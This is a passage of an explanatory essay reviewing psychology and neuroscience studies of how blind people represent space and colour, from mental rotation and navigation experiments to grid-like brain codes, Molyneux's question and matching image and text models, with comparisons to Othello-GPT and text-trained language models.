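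Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues found a similar effect for distance in 1978. People memorised a map, focused on one place in their mental image of it, and pressed a button when they could "see" a second place. They took longer when the second place was further from the first. Many researchers concluded that mental images have a spatial format, in which places further apart on the map are further apart in the image. If the mind stored the map as a list of statements, like the system with arbitrary labels on the 3 by 3 board, there would be no obvious reason for a distant place to take longer to find.

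Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, argues that people take longer to imagine looking across a greater distance because of tacit knowledge, which they may not be able to put into words. They know that looking across a greater distance takes longer, so they reproduce the delay when they imagine it. He compares the mind to a box that emits English words in Morse code. Two short pulses (i) usually come before a single short one (e), except after the longer pattern for c. Taking the box apart would not explain this, because it comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". Similarly, someone who imagines a performance of the Minute Waltz should take about a minute, whatever format the mind uses for music.

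If knowledge produces the delay, the delay should disappear in some other tasks. Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon asked people to imagine a map on which a light went off at one place just as another came on elsewhere. The time people took to "see" the new light was unrelated to the distance between the two places. Distance also had no effect when people focused on one place, then a second, and gave the compass direction from the second back to the first.

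Pylyshyn assumes by default that mental images use the same kind of representation as other reasoning, though he admits he doesn't believe this in his "heart of hearts". He thinks nobody has yet clearly explained how images differ. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) replied that tacit knowledge is at best an incomplete explanation and that evidence about the brain is crucial to settling the debate.

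Researchers can measure the distances between a neural network's codes directly, but these psychologists had to infer the format from response times. Whatever the format, response times that rise steadily with distance show that people know the distances, because nobody could imitate a longer journey to the lighthouse without knowing that it is further away.

Testing people blind from birth can show whether these effects depend on sight. Pylyshyn explains the effects by people's knowledge of what things would look like, which someone who has never seen doesn't have. If blind people show the same effects, his explanation has to include knowledge of touch and movement. Since a hand also takes longer to reach a distant object, this is a small change, and the idea that mental images are inner pictures would need a larger one.

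### Turning letters by touch

In 1976, Gloria Marmor and Larry Zaback gave people pairs of nonsense shapes to feel and asked whether the two shapes were the same. *Mental rotation and the frame of reference in blind and sighted individuals* (Carpenter and Eisenberg, 1978) reports that people blind from birth seemed to mentally rotate the shapes more slowly than people who had lost their sight at about 15, who were slower than blindfolded sighted people.

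Carpenter and Eisenberg used single letters instead. They tested 12 students aged 15 to 18 at a school for blind children. All were blind from birth, although seven had had very limited vision at some point. Each student felt a raised P or F in one of six orientations and said whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. The instructions didn't mention rotation. Two groups of 12 sighted college students did the same task, one by touch while blindfolded and one by sight.

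| Group | Extra time for an upside-down letter | Implied speed of rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, by touch | 0.69 seconds | 260° per second |
| Sighted, by touch | about 0.5 seconds | 360° per second |
| Sighted, by sight | 0.35 seconds | 510° per second |

The blind students' times rose in almost a straight line as the letter turned further from upright, and they made errors on only about 2% of trials. The five who had never seen anything performed almost the same as the other seven. Although the blind students rotated letters more slowly than the blindfolded group, they were faster when the letter was upright. Carpenter and Eisenberg suggest this was because the blind students read braille and most had used a device that turns print into a pattern on the fingertip.

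A student could also solve the task with a list of features, one for each orientation, which would be a symbolic substitute for rotation. For example, an upright F has its two short bars at the top right of the stem, and an upside-down F has them at the bottom left. Two students said they looked for features like these, but their times rose with the angle, as everyone else's did.

Carpenter and Eisenberg conclude that mental rotation requires representing where the parts of a letter are, but not specifically visual properties such as colour or brightness. Pylyshyn extended the tacit-knowledge explanation to rotation because changing the instructions and the task can alter the results. His explanation seems less convincing here than for map scanning, since nobody told the students to imagine any movement. They might still have chosen to imagine turning the letter by hand.

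Another experiment tested what people treat as upright. When sighted participants angled their forearms at 60°, their pattern of response times also shifted by 60°, so they were judging the letters relative to the hand. The blind students' results were the same whether they reached to the side or straight ahead. They may have used the body, the table or the room as a reference instead of the hand, although Carpenter and Eisenberg did not repeat the angled-arm test with them.

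### Scanning a disc and a room

Kerr adapted the map experiment for touch in 1983. Ten people blind from birth explored a board with seven raised figures, then imagined moving from one figure to another. Their times increased linearly with distance, though they were slower than sighted people who had learned the layout by sight. However, *Structural properties of spatial representations in blind people* (Afonso, Blum et al., 2010) points out that only four of the ten were totally blind. In 1998, Röder and Rösler found the same linear increase in blind people, but no difference in speed between blind and sighted people.

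Afonso and colleagues tested three groups of 24 people: blindfolded sighted people, people who had gone blind after the age of six, and people who had been totally blind from birth. They all learned the positions of six landmarks around a circular island. Half of each group heard a description that gave the positions as hours on a clock face, with a lighthouse at 1, a creek at 2, a hut halfway between 2 and 3, and a cave at 7. The other half felt magnets on a disc 50 cm across. On the disc, the lighthouse was 50 cm from the cave, and the creek was 6.5 cm from the hut. Participants then heard pairs of landmark names and imagined a spot moving from one landmark to the other.

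A second experiment, with 54 people, used the same clock positions on a circle three metres across in a real room. Household sounds replaced the landmarks. Half of each group learned the positions from words. The other half walked to each sound, which was played through headphones so that it seemed to come from a fixed place in the room. The table shows the correlation between distance and each group's average time.

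| How people learned the layout | Sighted, blindfolded | Blind later in life | Blind from birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc, from a description | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Disc, by touch | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Room, from a description | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Room, by walking | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The people blind from birth did badly with the disc but very well in the room, while the sighted people did badly only after walking around blindfolded. The groups were small, with 9 or 12 people each, and each correlation covers only 9 or 10 distances. But the differences are large, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that blindness causes a general inability to represent distances.

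Afonso and colleagues offer several explanations for the results with the disc. It stood upright, which may be unnatural for exploring by touch. The experimenter also moved one of the participant's hands from magnet to magnet at a set pace, whereas Röder and Rösler had let people explore freely with both hands. People blind from birth may also find it easier to learn a space they can walk through than one within arm's reach.

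Pylyshyn's objection applies strongly to this study, because participants were told to imagine the spot moving in a straight line at a constant speed. Anyone who knew the distances could have produced the expected times, however they represented those distances mentally. The low correlations are therefore more informative than the high ones. The blind people who learned the disc by touch could put every magnet back within a centimetre of its place, and the sighted people who had walked around the room could point to every sound to within 10°, but neither group's times followed the distances. A person can apparently know each position without having the distances between them ready to use.

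### A blind child's new routes

Walking between places gives more direct evidence than response times. *Spatial knowledge in a young blind child* (Landau, Spelke and Gleitman, 1984) studied Kelli, a girl who was born about three months early and lost her sight soon after birth. At 31 months, she entered an unfamiliar playroom with her mother. An experimenter walked her from her mother's chair to a pile of pillows and back, twice, then did the same with a table and a toy basket. Kelli then had to go directly between the pillows, table and basket.

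She had not walked those routes before, but she could work them out from the ones she had. Suppose two objects are at distances a and b from the chair, and the angle between the routes to them is θ. The direct distance d between them is then given by

d² = a² + b² − 2ab cos θ

For example, if the objects are 6 and 8 feet away at a right angle, the direct route between them is 10 feet long. A child doesn't need to know the formula, but some part of her mind has to use the angle and the distances. Baumgartner and colleagues' random-walk network solved a similar problem when it completed a loop through a grid.

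Landau and colleagues counted a walk as successful if it ended within a 40° sector around the target, as seen from the starting point. Someone who walked in random directions would succeed about one time in nine.

| Test | Successful walks |
|---|---|
| New routes between objects | 8 of 12 |
| New routes between places, most without an object | 7 of 12 |
| To a place from which someone had just called | 8 of 12 |
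| After the objects had moved a quarter turn around the room | 4 of 8 |
| With an experimenter who didn't know which target was correct | 8 of 8 |
| To an object whose position Kelli had not learned | 2 of 12 |
| To a basket shown on a raised map | 10 of 13 |

Five blindfolded sighted children, aged about three, averaged 7.4 successes out of 12 on the first test, almost the same as Kelli. Six adults averaged 10.8. Kelli was less good at judging distance. When no object marked the target, her walks were too long or too short by 27% on average.

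The later tests ruled out several other explanations. After the quarter turn, Kelli went to an object's old position only once in eight walks, so she wasn't following a smell or sound from the room. When she hadn't learned where an object was, she asked for help every time and sometimes walked straight past it, so she wasn't using echoes either.

*Spatial navigation by congenitally blind individuals* (Schinazi, Thrash and Chebat, 2016) reports that the psychologists Susanna Millar and Lynn Liben thought such results need not reflect Euclidean geometry, because Kelli's paths were curved and she might have used sounds. The curves seem the weaker objection, since she also walked in curves towards a place from which she had just heard a voice. Sound is harder to rule out completely, because even the experimenter who didn't know the correct target kept talking from the starting point, which gave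 Kelli a fixed reference behind her.

The order of the walks is also a problem. In the first test, Kelli walked between the table and the basket four times in a row, then did the same for each of the other two pairs. If she went wrong, the experimenter helped her reach the target. So only three of the 12 walks followed a strictly new route. The sighted children followed the same procedure, so the comparison with them is fair, but the number of true inferences is much smaller than the totals, and Kelli was only one child.

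### Routes and overviews

A route description of a town follows a walker's path ("turn left at the bridge"), while a survey description gives an overview, as if from above ("the bridge is north of the church"). Noordzij, Zuidhoek and Postma (2006), in *The influence of visual experience on the ability to form spatial mental models*, had blind and sighted people learn a place from one kind of description and then compare distances within it. Afonso and colleagues report that the blind participants could do this after either kind, and that their response times followed the same pattern as those of the sighted participants. But the blind participants did better after the route description, and the sighted participants did better after the survey description.

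This preference makes sense, because blind people usually get to know a large place by moving through it. It is less clear whether blindness also impairs survey knowledge. *Spatial representations in blind people* cites studies that found such a deficit in people blind from birth and others that challenge it. Tinti, Adenzato and colleagues (2006) take the second view in *Visual experience is not necessary for efficient survey spatial cognition*.

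Blind people do worse than sighted people on some spatial tasks. In *The influence of visual experience on visual and spatial imagery*, people heard two clock times and judged at which time the clock's hands would form the larger angle. People who had gone blind early made more errors than sighted people.

Researchers often associate blindness with egocentric coding, in which people remember places relative to their own bodies. Sighted people still learn how places relate to one another (allocentric coding), even though light, like touch and sound, reaches them from a direction relative to the body. Schinazi and colleagues think the association may come partly from how the experiments were designed, and call for direct comparisons between tasks that favour egocentric coding and those that favour allocentric coding. Kelli's raised map, for instance, lay on her lap and faced the same way as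 the room, so she could use it without changing viewpoint.

### Whether the difference lasts

Schinazi and colleagues describe three ways in which the gap between blind and sighted people could change with experience:

| Model | The gap over time | Example of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent | Closes | Blind and sighted people do equally well at finding new paths among objects in a room |
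| Cumulative | Widens | Blind children became worse over time at judging straight-line directions around their homes and neighbourhoods |
| Persistent | Stays the same | Blind people did worse in many studies of distance, direction and mental rotation |

The number of studies behind the persistent model is misleading, because most tested people only once, which can reveal a gap but not whether it is growing or shrinking. Schinazi and colleagues also see little support for the cumulative model. Some striking results support the convergent model. In one study, people blind from birth walked two routes and then did better than blindfolded sighted people at finding shortcuts, judging distances and directions, and drawing maps.

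That result may partly reflect sighted people's lack of practice at finding their way blindfolded. Schinazi and colleagues argue that researchers learn about ability only if each group can use the strategy that suits it. If everyone has to use the same strategy, a difference in scores may only reflect which group it suits. *Imagery and blindness* (Millar, 2002) also discusses what researchers should not infer from such comparisons of efficiency. Tests of language models have the same weakness. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved far more mazes from a list of connected cells than from a grid of characters.

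More recent reviews mostly describe a difference in learning speed. *Neural substrates of spatial processing and navigation in blindness* attributes the gap more to the extra time and exploration that blind people need to learn a new place than to an inability to represent space. *Missing images* agrees that learning seems to take longer, and concludes that blindness from birth does not generally impair navigation or the mental representation of space. But *How path integration abilities of blind people change in different exploration conditions* still cites evidence that blind people may be worse at inferring new routes and adjusting to changes of perspective.

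### Chess without sight of the board

Sighted people can also keep track of a board they can't see. In blindfold chess, players hear their opponent's moves as the names of pieces and squares, and call out their own. Their input is therefore very similar to Othello-GPT's.

In the 1890s the French psychologist Alfred Binet asked strong chess players how they played without seeing the board, expecting them to describe vivid inner pictures. Some did, but many said they didn't see the colours or shapes of the pieces and just knew where each piece was and what it could do. These reports suggest that a player can keep track of a board without a detailed mental picture, though people aren't always right about how their own minds work. For example, two of Carpenter and Eisenberg's students said they didn't mentally rotate the letters, yet their times looked the same as everyone else's.

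In Pertti Saariluoma's 1991 experiments, chess players found it harder to follow a game by ear if they had to do a visual and spatial task at the same time. Repeating a word aloud interfered much less, which suggests that they weren't simply rehearsing the list of moves. They also remembered positions from real games much better than positions from random legal moves. Othello-GPT had no such familiar patterns to rely on, because its training games were random.

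In 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared games by 23 grandmasters, using a chess program to find their blunders. The grandmasters blundered no more often in fast blindfold games than in fast games with a board in view. But they had spent years looking at chessboards, so their blindfold games show how well people can update a familiar board from words alone, not whether they could have learned its layout that way.

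### What words add to experience

The experiments with blind people have a similar limit. Kelli learned the playroom by walking through it, and the students felt their letters. Blind people also get spatial information from hearing. According to *Spatial Competence and Brain Plasticity in Congenital Blindness via Sensory Substitution Devices*, studies at Cornell University in 1944 found that blind people could detect obstacles only when they could hear.

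The descriptions that Afonso and colleagues used come closest to a model's situation. People blind from birth heard the same clock positions in both experiments, yet the correlation between time and distance was 0.38 for the disc and 0.92 for the room. Several things differed between the experiments, so the cause is uncertain. But before hearing the descriptions of the room, the participants had followed its walls and walked from the edge of the imaginary circle to its centre. The descriptions may have worked so well because they placed new locations in a space that the participants already knew from moving through it. A follower of Harnad would similarly say that people can learn about uranium from hearsay because they have learned enough other words from experience.

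Kelli also had a human brain, which may come prepared for learning about space. Landau and colleagues think it does, and that no environment is rich enough to teach a child about space unless the child is ready to learn it. Kelli could find her way around a new room after six walks out and back, whereas Othello-GPT started from random weights and trained on 20 million games. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Kelli had already spent 31 months in a world of rooms and furniture, but the difference still makes her a poor guide to what a network can learn from text.

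Blind people's success on spatial tasks shows that spatial representation doesn't require sight. Experiments with people can't easily show that text is enough, because nobody learns about space from words alone. Colour is a closer comparison to learning from text, since people blind from birth learn about it almost entirely from what others say.

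## What brain recordings from blind people show

Brain scans can test ideas about how blind people represent space more directly than response times and walking routes can, but they are far cruder than the methods available for Othello-GPT. Researchers can read the model's activations exactly, while a scanner measures blood oxygen in blocks of tissue a few millimetres across, each containing a vast number of neurons.

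### Detecting a grid from outside the skull

Some neurons in a rat's brain, called place cells, fire mainly when the rat is at one particular location. Grid cells, which researchers first described in rats in 2005, fire at many locations. If you mark every spot on the floor where one grid cell fires, the marks form a regular pattern in which each has six equally distant neighbours, like the centres of the hexagons in a honeycomb. Grid cells are in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, and many neuroscientists think they help to build an allocentric map of the animal's surroundings.

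Recordings from epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes have revealed similar neurons in people, but surgeons rarely have a reason to implant electrodes. In 2010, Christian Doeller and colleagues introduced an indirect method that uses functional MRI. The honeycomb pattern has three main axes, 60° apart, and a person can travel either way along each, so six directions of travel line up with the grid. If activity in the entorhinal cortex is slightly higher when a person travels in those directions, it should rise and fall once every 60° as the direction changes.

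The grid's orientation differs from person to person, so researchers first estimate it from part of the data. For each direction of travel θ, they fit

signal = a · cos(6θ) + b · sin(6θ)

and calculate the orientation φ = arctan(b/a) / 6. They then test whether the rest of the data follow cos(6(θ − φ)). If φ is 10°, for example, this formula gives 1 for travel at 10°, 70° and 130°, and −1 at 40° and 100°. The separate test matters because anyone can fit a wave to random noise, but the wave should not return at the same orientation in new data. Replacing 6 with 4 tests for a signal that repeats every 90°, as a square grid might produce, and researchers usually try 5, 7 and 8 as well.

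It is unclear why the aligned directions give a stronger signal. Some grid cells also respond to the direction of travel, and may respond most to aligned directions. Or travel in some directions may tire the cells more than travel in others. Researchers call the 60° pattern a "grid-like code" because they have not observed the grid cells themselves.

### Walking across a clock face

Sigismondi (2024), in *Spatial and Conceptual navigation in Early Blind people*, looked for this pattern in 19 early blind people and 19 sighted people of similar age. The blind participants had lost their sight by the age of five, most of them at birth, and had no visual memories. Everyone lay blindfolded in the scanner and imagined standing inside a large clock face. For example, they might hear "nine" and "twelve", imagine walking straight from one to the other, then hear "four" and say whether it was on their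 left or right (here, right). The 24 walks in each run covered directions 15° apart. Both groups knew the layout of a clock well, and the sighted group gave 95% correct answers and the blind group 92%.

In a second task, participants heard the same kinds of numbers but used them for arithmetic. The same brain regions were more active during imagined walking than during arithmetic in both groups: parts of the frontal and parietal cortex, and three regions best known for processing visual scenes. The hippocampus was not among them in either group, perhaps because the clock was so familiar.

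Blind participants had more activity in one region, the right inferior parietal cortex, which other studies link to egocentric coding. The difference was significant when the researchers searched only a small area chosen from an earlier study, but not in a strict search of the whole brain.

The entorhinal cortex gave a different result. In the table, p is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no pattern.

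| Pattern in the entorhinal cortex | Sighted | Early blind |
|---|---|---|
| Every 60°, left hemisphere | Yes (p = 0.007) | No (p = 0.64) |
| Every 60°, both hemispheres together | No (p = 0.30) | No (p = 0.76) |
| Every 90°, both hemispheres together | No | Yes (p = 0.006) |

The 90° pattern was clearly stronger in the blind group than in the sighted group (p = 0.003). The evidence for a group difference in the 60° pattern is less convincing. The difference was not significant (p = 0.14), partly because the blind participants varied so much. Even the sighted group showed the 60° pattern in only one hemisphere. A Bayesian analysis adds a little evidence that the blind group lacked the pattern, since their left-hemisphere data were about four times more likely if there was no 60° pattern than if there was one.

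### Finding the way back on a tennis court

The researchers also tested how well the same people navigated outside the scanner. On a questionnaire, the two groups were equally confident about finding their way, but the blind participants relied more on routes than on overviews. An experimenter then led them, all blindfolded, along paths across half a tennis court. They stopped twice on each path to estimate the distance and direction back to the start. The 19 blind participants did slightly worse than the 17 sighted people who returned for this test (p = 0.04), which is a little surprising because sighted people have little practice walking blindfolded.

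The strength of the 60° pattern did not predict accuracy on the clock task in either group. On the tennis court, neither the 60° nor the 90° pattern predicted accuracy, apart from one correlation produced by outliers, in which blind participants with a stronger 60° pattern seemed to perform worse. These results count against the idea that the 60° pattern is what makes people good at navigating, because people with a stronger pattern should then have been more accurate.

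Activity in the inferior parietal cortex was a better predictor, though only for the blind participants. Blind participants with more activity there were more accurate on the clock task (a correlation of 0.46) and on the tennis court (0.50), and had a stronger 90° pattern (0.51). The sighted group showed none of these correlations, but for the two measures of accuracy, the difference between the groups' correlations fell just short of significance. All these figures are rough because each group had only 19 people.

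### Why the signal might repeat every 90 degrees

Sigismondi suggests that the 90° pattern comes from thinking about space egocentrically. Blind people can't take in a whole layout at a glance, so they learn it one place at a time. They can remember a route as a series of moves to the left, right, front or back, which divides directions into quarters. Most of the blind participants said they mentally turned the clock until the start or end of the walk was in front of them. To do this, they may have measured each direction from a main axis, such as the line from 12 to 6. That axis and the one perpendicular to it could then have become the reference lines for the whole map.

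Other research fits this account. *Spatial memory and frames of reference* reports that people blind from birth do about as well as sighted people on egocentric tasks but worse on allocentric ones. Sighted people can also produce a 90° pattern, as they did in one experiment when they moved through a virtual maze of parallel corridors and in another when they retraced a path they had watched an avatar take across an open arena. In a third experiment, seeing a virtual version of their own body weakened the 60° pattern and increased parietal activity. The pattern may therefore depend more on how people solve a task than on whether they can see.

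The explanation does not fit one detail well. In the left hemisphere, the blind participants' 90° patterns tended to share an orientation, as we would expect if they had all anchored their maps to the clock. But this orientation was 30° away from the 12–6 and 3–9 lines, which is the angle between neighbouring hours. The patterns therefore lined up with a pair of axes such as 1–7 and 4–10, and it is hard to see why anyone would use those as reference lines.

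The study also compared people who differed in both eyesight and strategy, so it can't separate their effects. A simple test would be to ask sighted people to turn the clock in their minds before every walk. If this strategy produces the 90° pattern, they should show it too. Sigismondi proposes the opposite test, in which blind people imagine a place without perpendicular axes and the pattern should disappear.

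### A map of sounds

People seem to use grid-like codes for more than physical space. In a 2016 experiment, participants learned to imagine a drawing of a bird as its neck and legs changed length. When the researchers treated neck length and leg length as the two dimensions of a map, they found a 60° pattern for "directions" of change. The brain might have adapted its navigation system to organise other knowledge, which Sigismondi calls the scaffolding hypothesis. If so, early blindness should also alter the code for things that have no location.

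Bottini and Sigismondi (2025), in *Impact of Early Visual Deprivation on Grid-Like Coding during Conceptual Navigation*, tested this with 16 tones, one for each combination of four pitches and four durations. Participants heard two pairs of tones and judged whether the second pair changed in the same way as the first. For example, if the first pair rose by one step in pitch and grew longer by two steps, the second pair had to do the same. Each change was a move across a 4 by 4 grid, but the researchers never mentioned the grid and avoided spatial words in their instructions.

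The 60° pattern appeared in the 24 sighted participants but not in the 23 blind ones, and this time the difference between the groups was significant. According to the fuller account in Sigismondi's thesis, the analysis of the entorhinal cortex left out four of the blind participants, three of them because they performed no better than chance. The sighted group's pattern was clear after the first pair of tones but only marginal after the second, when participants had to compare two changes at once. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both used the same frontal and parietal regions to track how far apart two tones were on the grid.

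The blind participants did not show a 90° pattern. Sigismondi attributes this to the space of sounds having nothing like the clock's main axes. I find that only partly convincing, because pitch and duration are perpendicular axes, and the participants had practised telling tones apart on each one separately. A change in pitch alone should have been at least as natural a reference line as the line from 12 to 6 on the clock.

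### Similar skill, different geometry

Blind participants solved both tasks without a detectable 60° pattern, so people can apparently do such tasks without it. Similarly, rats with damage to the entorhinal cortex can still find their way in a water maze, though less precisely. In a 2015 study, adults with a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease had a weaker 60° pattern than other participants but did equally well on the task, apparently by relying more on the hippocampus. Sigismondi thinks the parietal cortex might compensate in a similar way in blind people. Blind people might also use a graph of linked places instead of a map with coordinates.

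This should make researchers cautious about looking for only one kind of code in a neural network. A researcher who tested the blind group only for a 60° pattern might have concluded that they had no internal map of the clock, even though they answered 92% of the questions correctly. A difference in geometry also wouldn't show that one group's representation is less grounded. Blind people can learn a clock's layout by touching a watch with raised markings, and that contact connects their representation to real clocks whether its pattern repeats every 60° or every 90°.

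The expected geometry also doesn't show that a representation is grounded. In 2018, Andrea Banino and colleagues reported grid-like units in an artificial agent that had learned to navigate virtual environments, but the units' honeycomb layout doesn't connect them to a place outside the simulation.

The brain scans also only recorded activity, whereas the Othello-GPT interventions changed it, so the 90° pattern could be a by-product of some other process that the brain uses for the task.

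### Navigating by tongue and by sound

A sensory substitution device turns information that people usually get by sight into touch or sound. *Neural Networks Mediating Perceptual Learning in Congenital Blindness* describes one that sends images from a camera to the tongue. A computer converts each image into small electrical pulses, which 100 electrodes deliver to an area two centimetres square, so the wearer feels the outline of an obstacle.

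In 2010, Ron Kupers and colleagues taught people blind from birth and blindfolded sighted people to navigate virtual routes with this device, then scanned their brains as they navigated. Both groups learned the task, but only the blind participants activated the visual cortex and the parahippocampal region, which helps sighted people recognise places. A second group of sighted people, who did the task by sight, had much the same pattern of activity as the blind participants.

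Part of that result may depend on the baseline, as it can with a probe. Kupers and colleagues compared brain activity during navigation with activity while participants felt scrambled pulses on the tongue, which requires less thought. In the clock study, blind participants also had more activity in visual areas than sighted participants when the researchers compared imagined walking with rest, but not when they compared it with arithmetic. Some of the extra activity may therefore reflect mental effort of any kind.

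Aggius-Vella, Chebat and colleagues (2023), in *Activation of human visual area V6 during egocentric navigation*, used the EyeCane, a device that turns distance into sound, with lower tones for walls further away. Nine people blind from birth used it to explore two virtual mazes, pressing keys to move. Fourteen sighted people explored the same mazes with both full vision and the sounds. The researchers focused on V6, an area between the parietal and occipital lobes that responds to the visual motion people see as they move.

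In the sighted group, V6 was more active in the mazes than in a control condition where the sights and sounds were scrambled. In the blind group, V6 activity did not differ between the mazes and the control condition at first. The blind participants then practised one of the mazes for three days, in sessions of about two hours. Afterwards, V6 in their right hemisphere responded more to both mazes, including the one they had not practised, than to scrambled sounds. Activity in the auditory cortex did not differ between the conditions, so the sounds alone are unlikely to explain the change.

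Aggius-Vella and colleagues conclude that V6 can specialise in navigation without any visual experience. Impressively, a few days of practice were enough in adults who had never seen. However, no sighted group learned to navigate by sound alone, so the study can't show whether blindness contributed to the change. The researchers found no significant difference between the blind and sighted groups after training, but with only nine blind participants, they could easily have missed a moderate one.

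Other studies mostly agree that blind and sighted people use similar regions. *Missing images* cites a meta-analysis of 31 studies that found significant overlap between the brain structures that support spatial tasks in the two groups. By contrast, *Neural patterns during cognitive map formation and navigation* describes different patterns of activity in sighted people, people blind from birth and people who went blind later, after all three groups had learned a maze with their fingers. Even complete overlap would be little evidence about format. In the clock study, the groups used the same network of regions, but one region in the wider navigation system showed different patterns.

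### Colours known only from words

*Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* calls properties such as size and shape "remappable" because people usually learn about them by sight but can also use another sense. People can perceive colour only by sight. Still, blind people today know a good deal more about colour than the blind man John Locke described in 1690, who thought that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet.

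In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked people blind from birth and sighted people to sort or order animals by size, height, shape, skin texture and colour. The groups largely agreed on everything except colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest property to put into words, so blind people should have done best on it if they learned about appearance by remembering descriptions such as "elephants are grey". The blind participants' errors suggested that they had worked out many of the answers from what kind of animal each one was and where it lived.

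A second study from Bedny's group, in 2021, tested knowledge of colour facts separately from understanding of how colour works. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs are red. But both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to share a colour more often than two cars. They also gave similar explanations and made similar predictions about objects they had never heard of. The blind participants seem to have learned the principles from language better than they learned the individual facts.

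Brain scans can help show what form this knowledge takes. In an experiment described in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, blind and sighted people were given pairs of colour names and judged how similar the colours were. The researchers looked for regions whose activity changed with the similarity of the colours. In sighted people, they found this effect in an area of the visual cortex that processes colour, while in blind people they found it in regions of the upper temporal lobe involved in language.

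Xiaoying Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2020 by asking blind and sighted people about the colours of objects. Some brain regions supported this knowledge only in the sighted people, but the left dorsal anterior temporal lobe supported it in both groups. The researchers concluded that the brain holds at least two forms of knowledge, one derived from the senses and one from language and reasoning. In 2021, Yanchao Bi, who had worked on the study, developed this into a general theory of "dual coding", in which the anterior temporal region and the wider language network hold the language-derived form.

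The same part of the brain may be important for other things that blind people cannot perceive. *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind* (Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues, 2018) compared blind participants' brain activity for words such as "rainbow" and "red" with their activity for "rain", "cup" and "justice". Activity in the anterior temporal lobe varied with how far the participants could perceive what a word refers to. In this respect, "rainbow" is more like "justice" for someone born blind than for a sighted person.

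If sighted people have both forms of colour knowledge, the language-derived form is more than a substitute for sight. The two forms may also depend on each other. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* argues that the visual cortex needs a connection with the language system to represent what colour things are. Yet Zhao, Xin and colleagues found such knowledge in monkeys, which have no developed language system (*Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain*, 2024). Perhaps the human visual cortex has come to rely on language to represent this knowledge, although the monkey visual cortex can do so without it.

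Blind people learned about colour from words, but their knowledge is hard to describe as a set of arbitrary labels, because the experiment with colour names found a code for how similar the colours are. A code derived from language can therefore preserve relations among the things it represents, much as word counts preserve relations among cities.

A blind person who asks for the red jumper also seems to be talking about more than words. This supports Coelho Mollo and Millière's view of reference, but a follower of Harnad could reply, as with uranium, that the blind person has worn jumpers and held bananas, while a model trained only on text has learned about both bananas and red from words alone.

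## Models trained with and without images

In 1688 the Dublin politician William Molyneux wrote to John Locke to ask whether a person born blind, who had learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch, could tell by looking which was which if they suddenly gained sight. Both men thought not, which would mean that people have to learn from experience which look goes with which feel. If the person could tell, that would suggest that touch and sight share a format for shape.

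A model trained only on text has similarly learned about cubes without seeing one. Researchers can compare its internal representations with those of a model trained on images, or add images to its training and see what changes.

### Newly sighted people

A 2011 study by Richard Held and colleagues tested Molyneux's question on five patients in India, aged 8 to 17. All five had been blind from birth and could tell little more than light from dark. Surgeons removed cataracts from four of them and gave the fifth a new cornea. Within two days of surgery, the patients felt or saw a shape like a toy building block and then had to pick the same shape from a pair.

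| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Feel a shape, then find it by touch | 98% |
| See a shape, then find it by sight | 92% |
| Feel a shape, then find it by sight | 58% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the patients had almost no ability to recognise by sight what they had just felt. But when Held and colleagues later retested three of them, one after only five days, all three did clearly better than chance without any training.

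Clarke (2016), in *Investigating what felt shapes look like*, argues that this kind of experiment can't settle the question either way. The patients may have failed because they could not yet see whole objects. They could have matched one seen shape to another by comparing edges and colours, but that wouldn't help them match a seen shape to a felt one. Success would have been ambiguous too, because, as Leibniz pointed out about Molyneux's question, a clever patient could work out which shape was which by reasoning. A cube seen face on has four axes of symmetry, while a sphere has infinitely many. *Newly Sighted Perceivers and the Relation Between Sight and Touch* adds another possible explanation for success, from the philosopher Gareth Evans. The brain might have a built-in link that brings the feel of a square to mind whenever the person sees one, even if the two senses represent squares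 quite differently.

### Matching words to pictures without a dictionary

Leibniz's patient matches two sets of experiences by their structure alone. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tried to match images and words the same way. They took models trained on images and models trained on text, and calculated an average code for each concept in each model. They then looked for the pairing that best fit the similarities between concepts in one model to those in the other, using no examples of which picture goes with which word.

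Suppose an image model gives cats and dogs a similarity of 0.8, cats and planes 0.1, and dogs and planes 0.2. A text model has codes for the same three concepts, but someone has replaced their names with X, Y and Z. The similarity is 0.3 for X and Y, 0.7 for X and Z, and 0.1 for Y and Z. For each possible pairing, we add up the squared differences:

mismatch = Σ (similarity in the image model − similarity in the text model)²

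| X, Y and Z stand for | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| Dog, plane, cat | 0.02 |
| Cat, plane, dog | 0.06 |
| Any of the four pairings in which Y is not the plane | 0.50 or more |

The first pairing fits best, but only by a little. A little noise could make the method swap the cat and the dog, but it would take much more to misplace the plane. If cats and dogs were equally similar to planes, the method could not tell cats from dogs, just as the four symmetries of Othello are indistinguishable under random play.

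Even ten concepts can be paired in 3.6 million ways, so the researchers had to develop an efficient search. Across 33 image models and 27 text models, they found better-than-chance matches for many sets of concepts, though accuracy depended heavily on which concepts were in the set. They also showed that the fit between the two kinds of model gets steadily worse as more of the correct pairs are shuffled, but they report in a footnote that networks with random weights give the same result. Some of the shared structure must therefore already be in the pictures and captions.

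A follow-up, *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, October 2026), matched individual images with individual captions. Its method first sorts each model's codes into 30 clusters and matches the clusters. It then alternates between pairing single items and finding the rotation that best fits those pairs. The score is the share of captions that end up closer to an image than its true caption does, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The average score was 0.154, which would rank the right caption about 770th out of 5,000. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with their captions, scored 0.0006, which would rank the right caption about third.

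The match is crude but useful. Without labelled images, the aligned models put 47.4% of images into the correct one of ten categories, compared with 10% by guessing. So models trained only on text have learned some of the same relations between things that image models learn from pictures.

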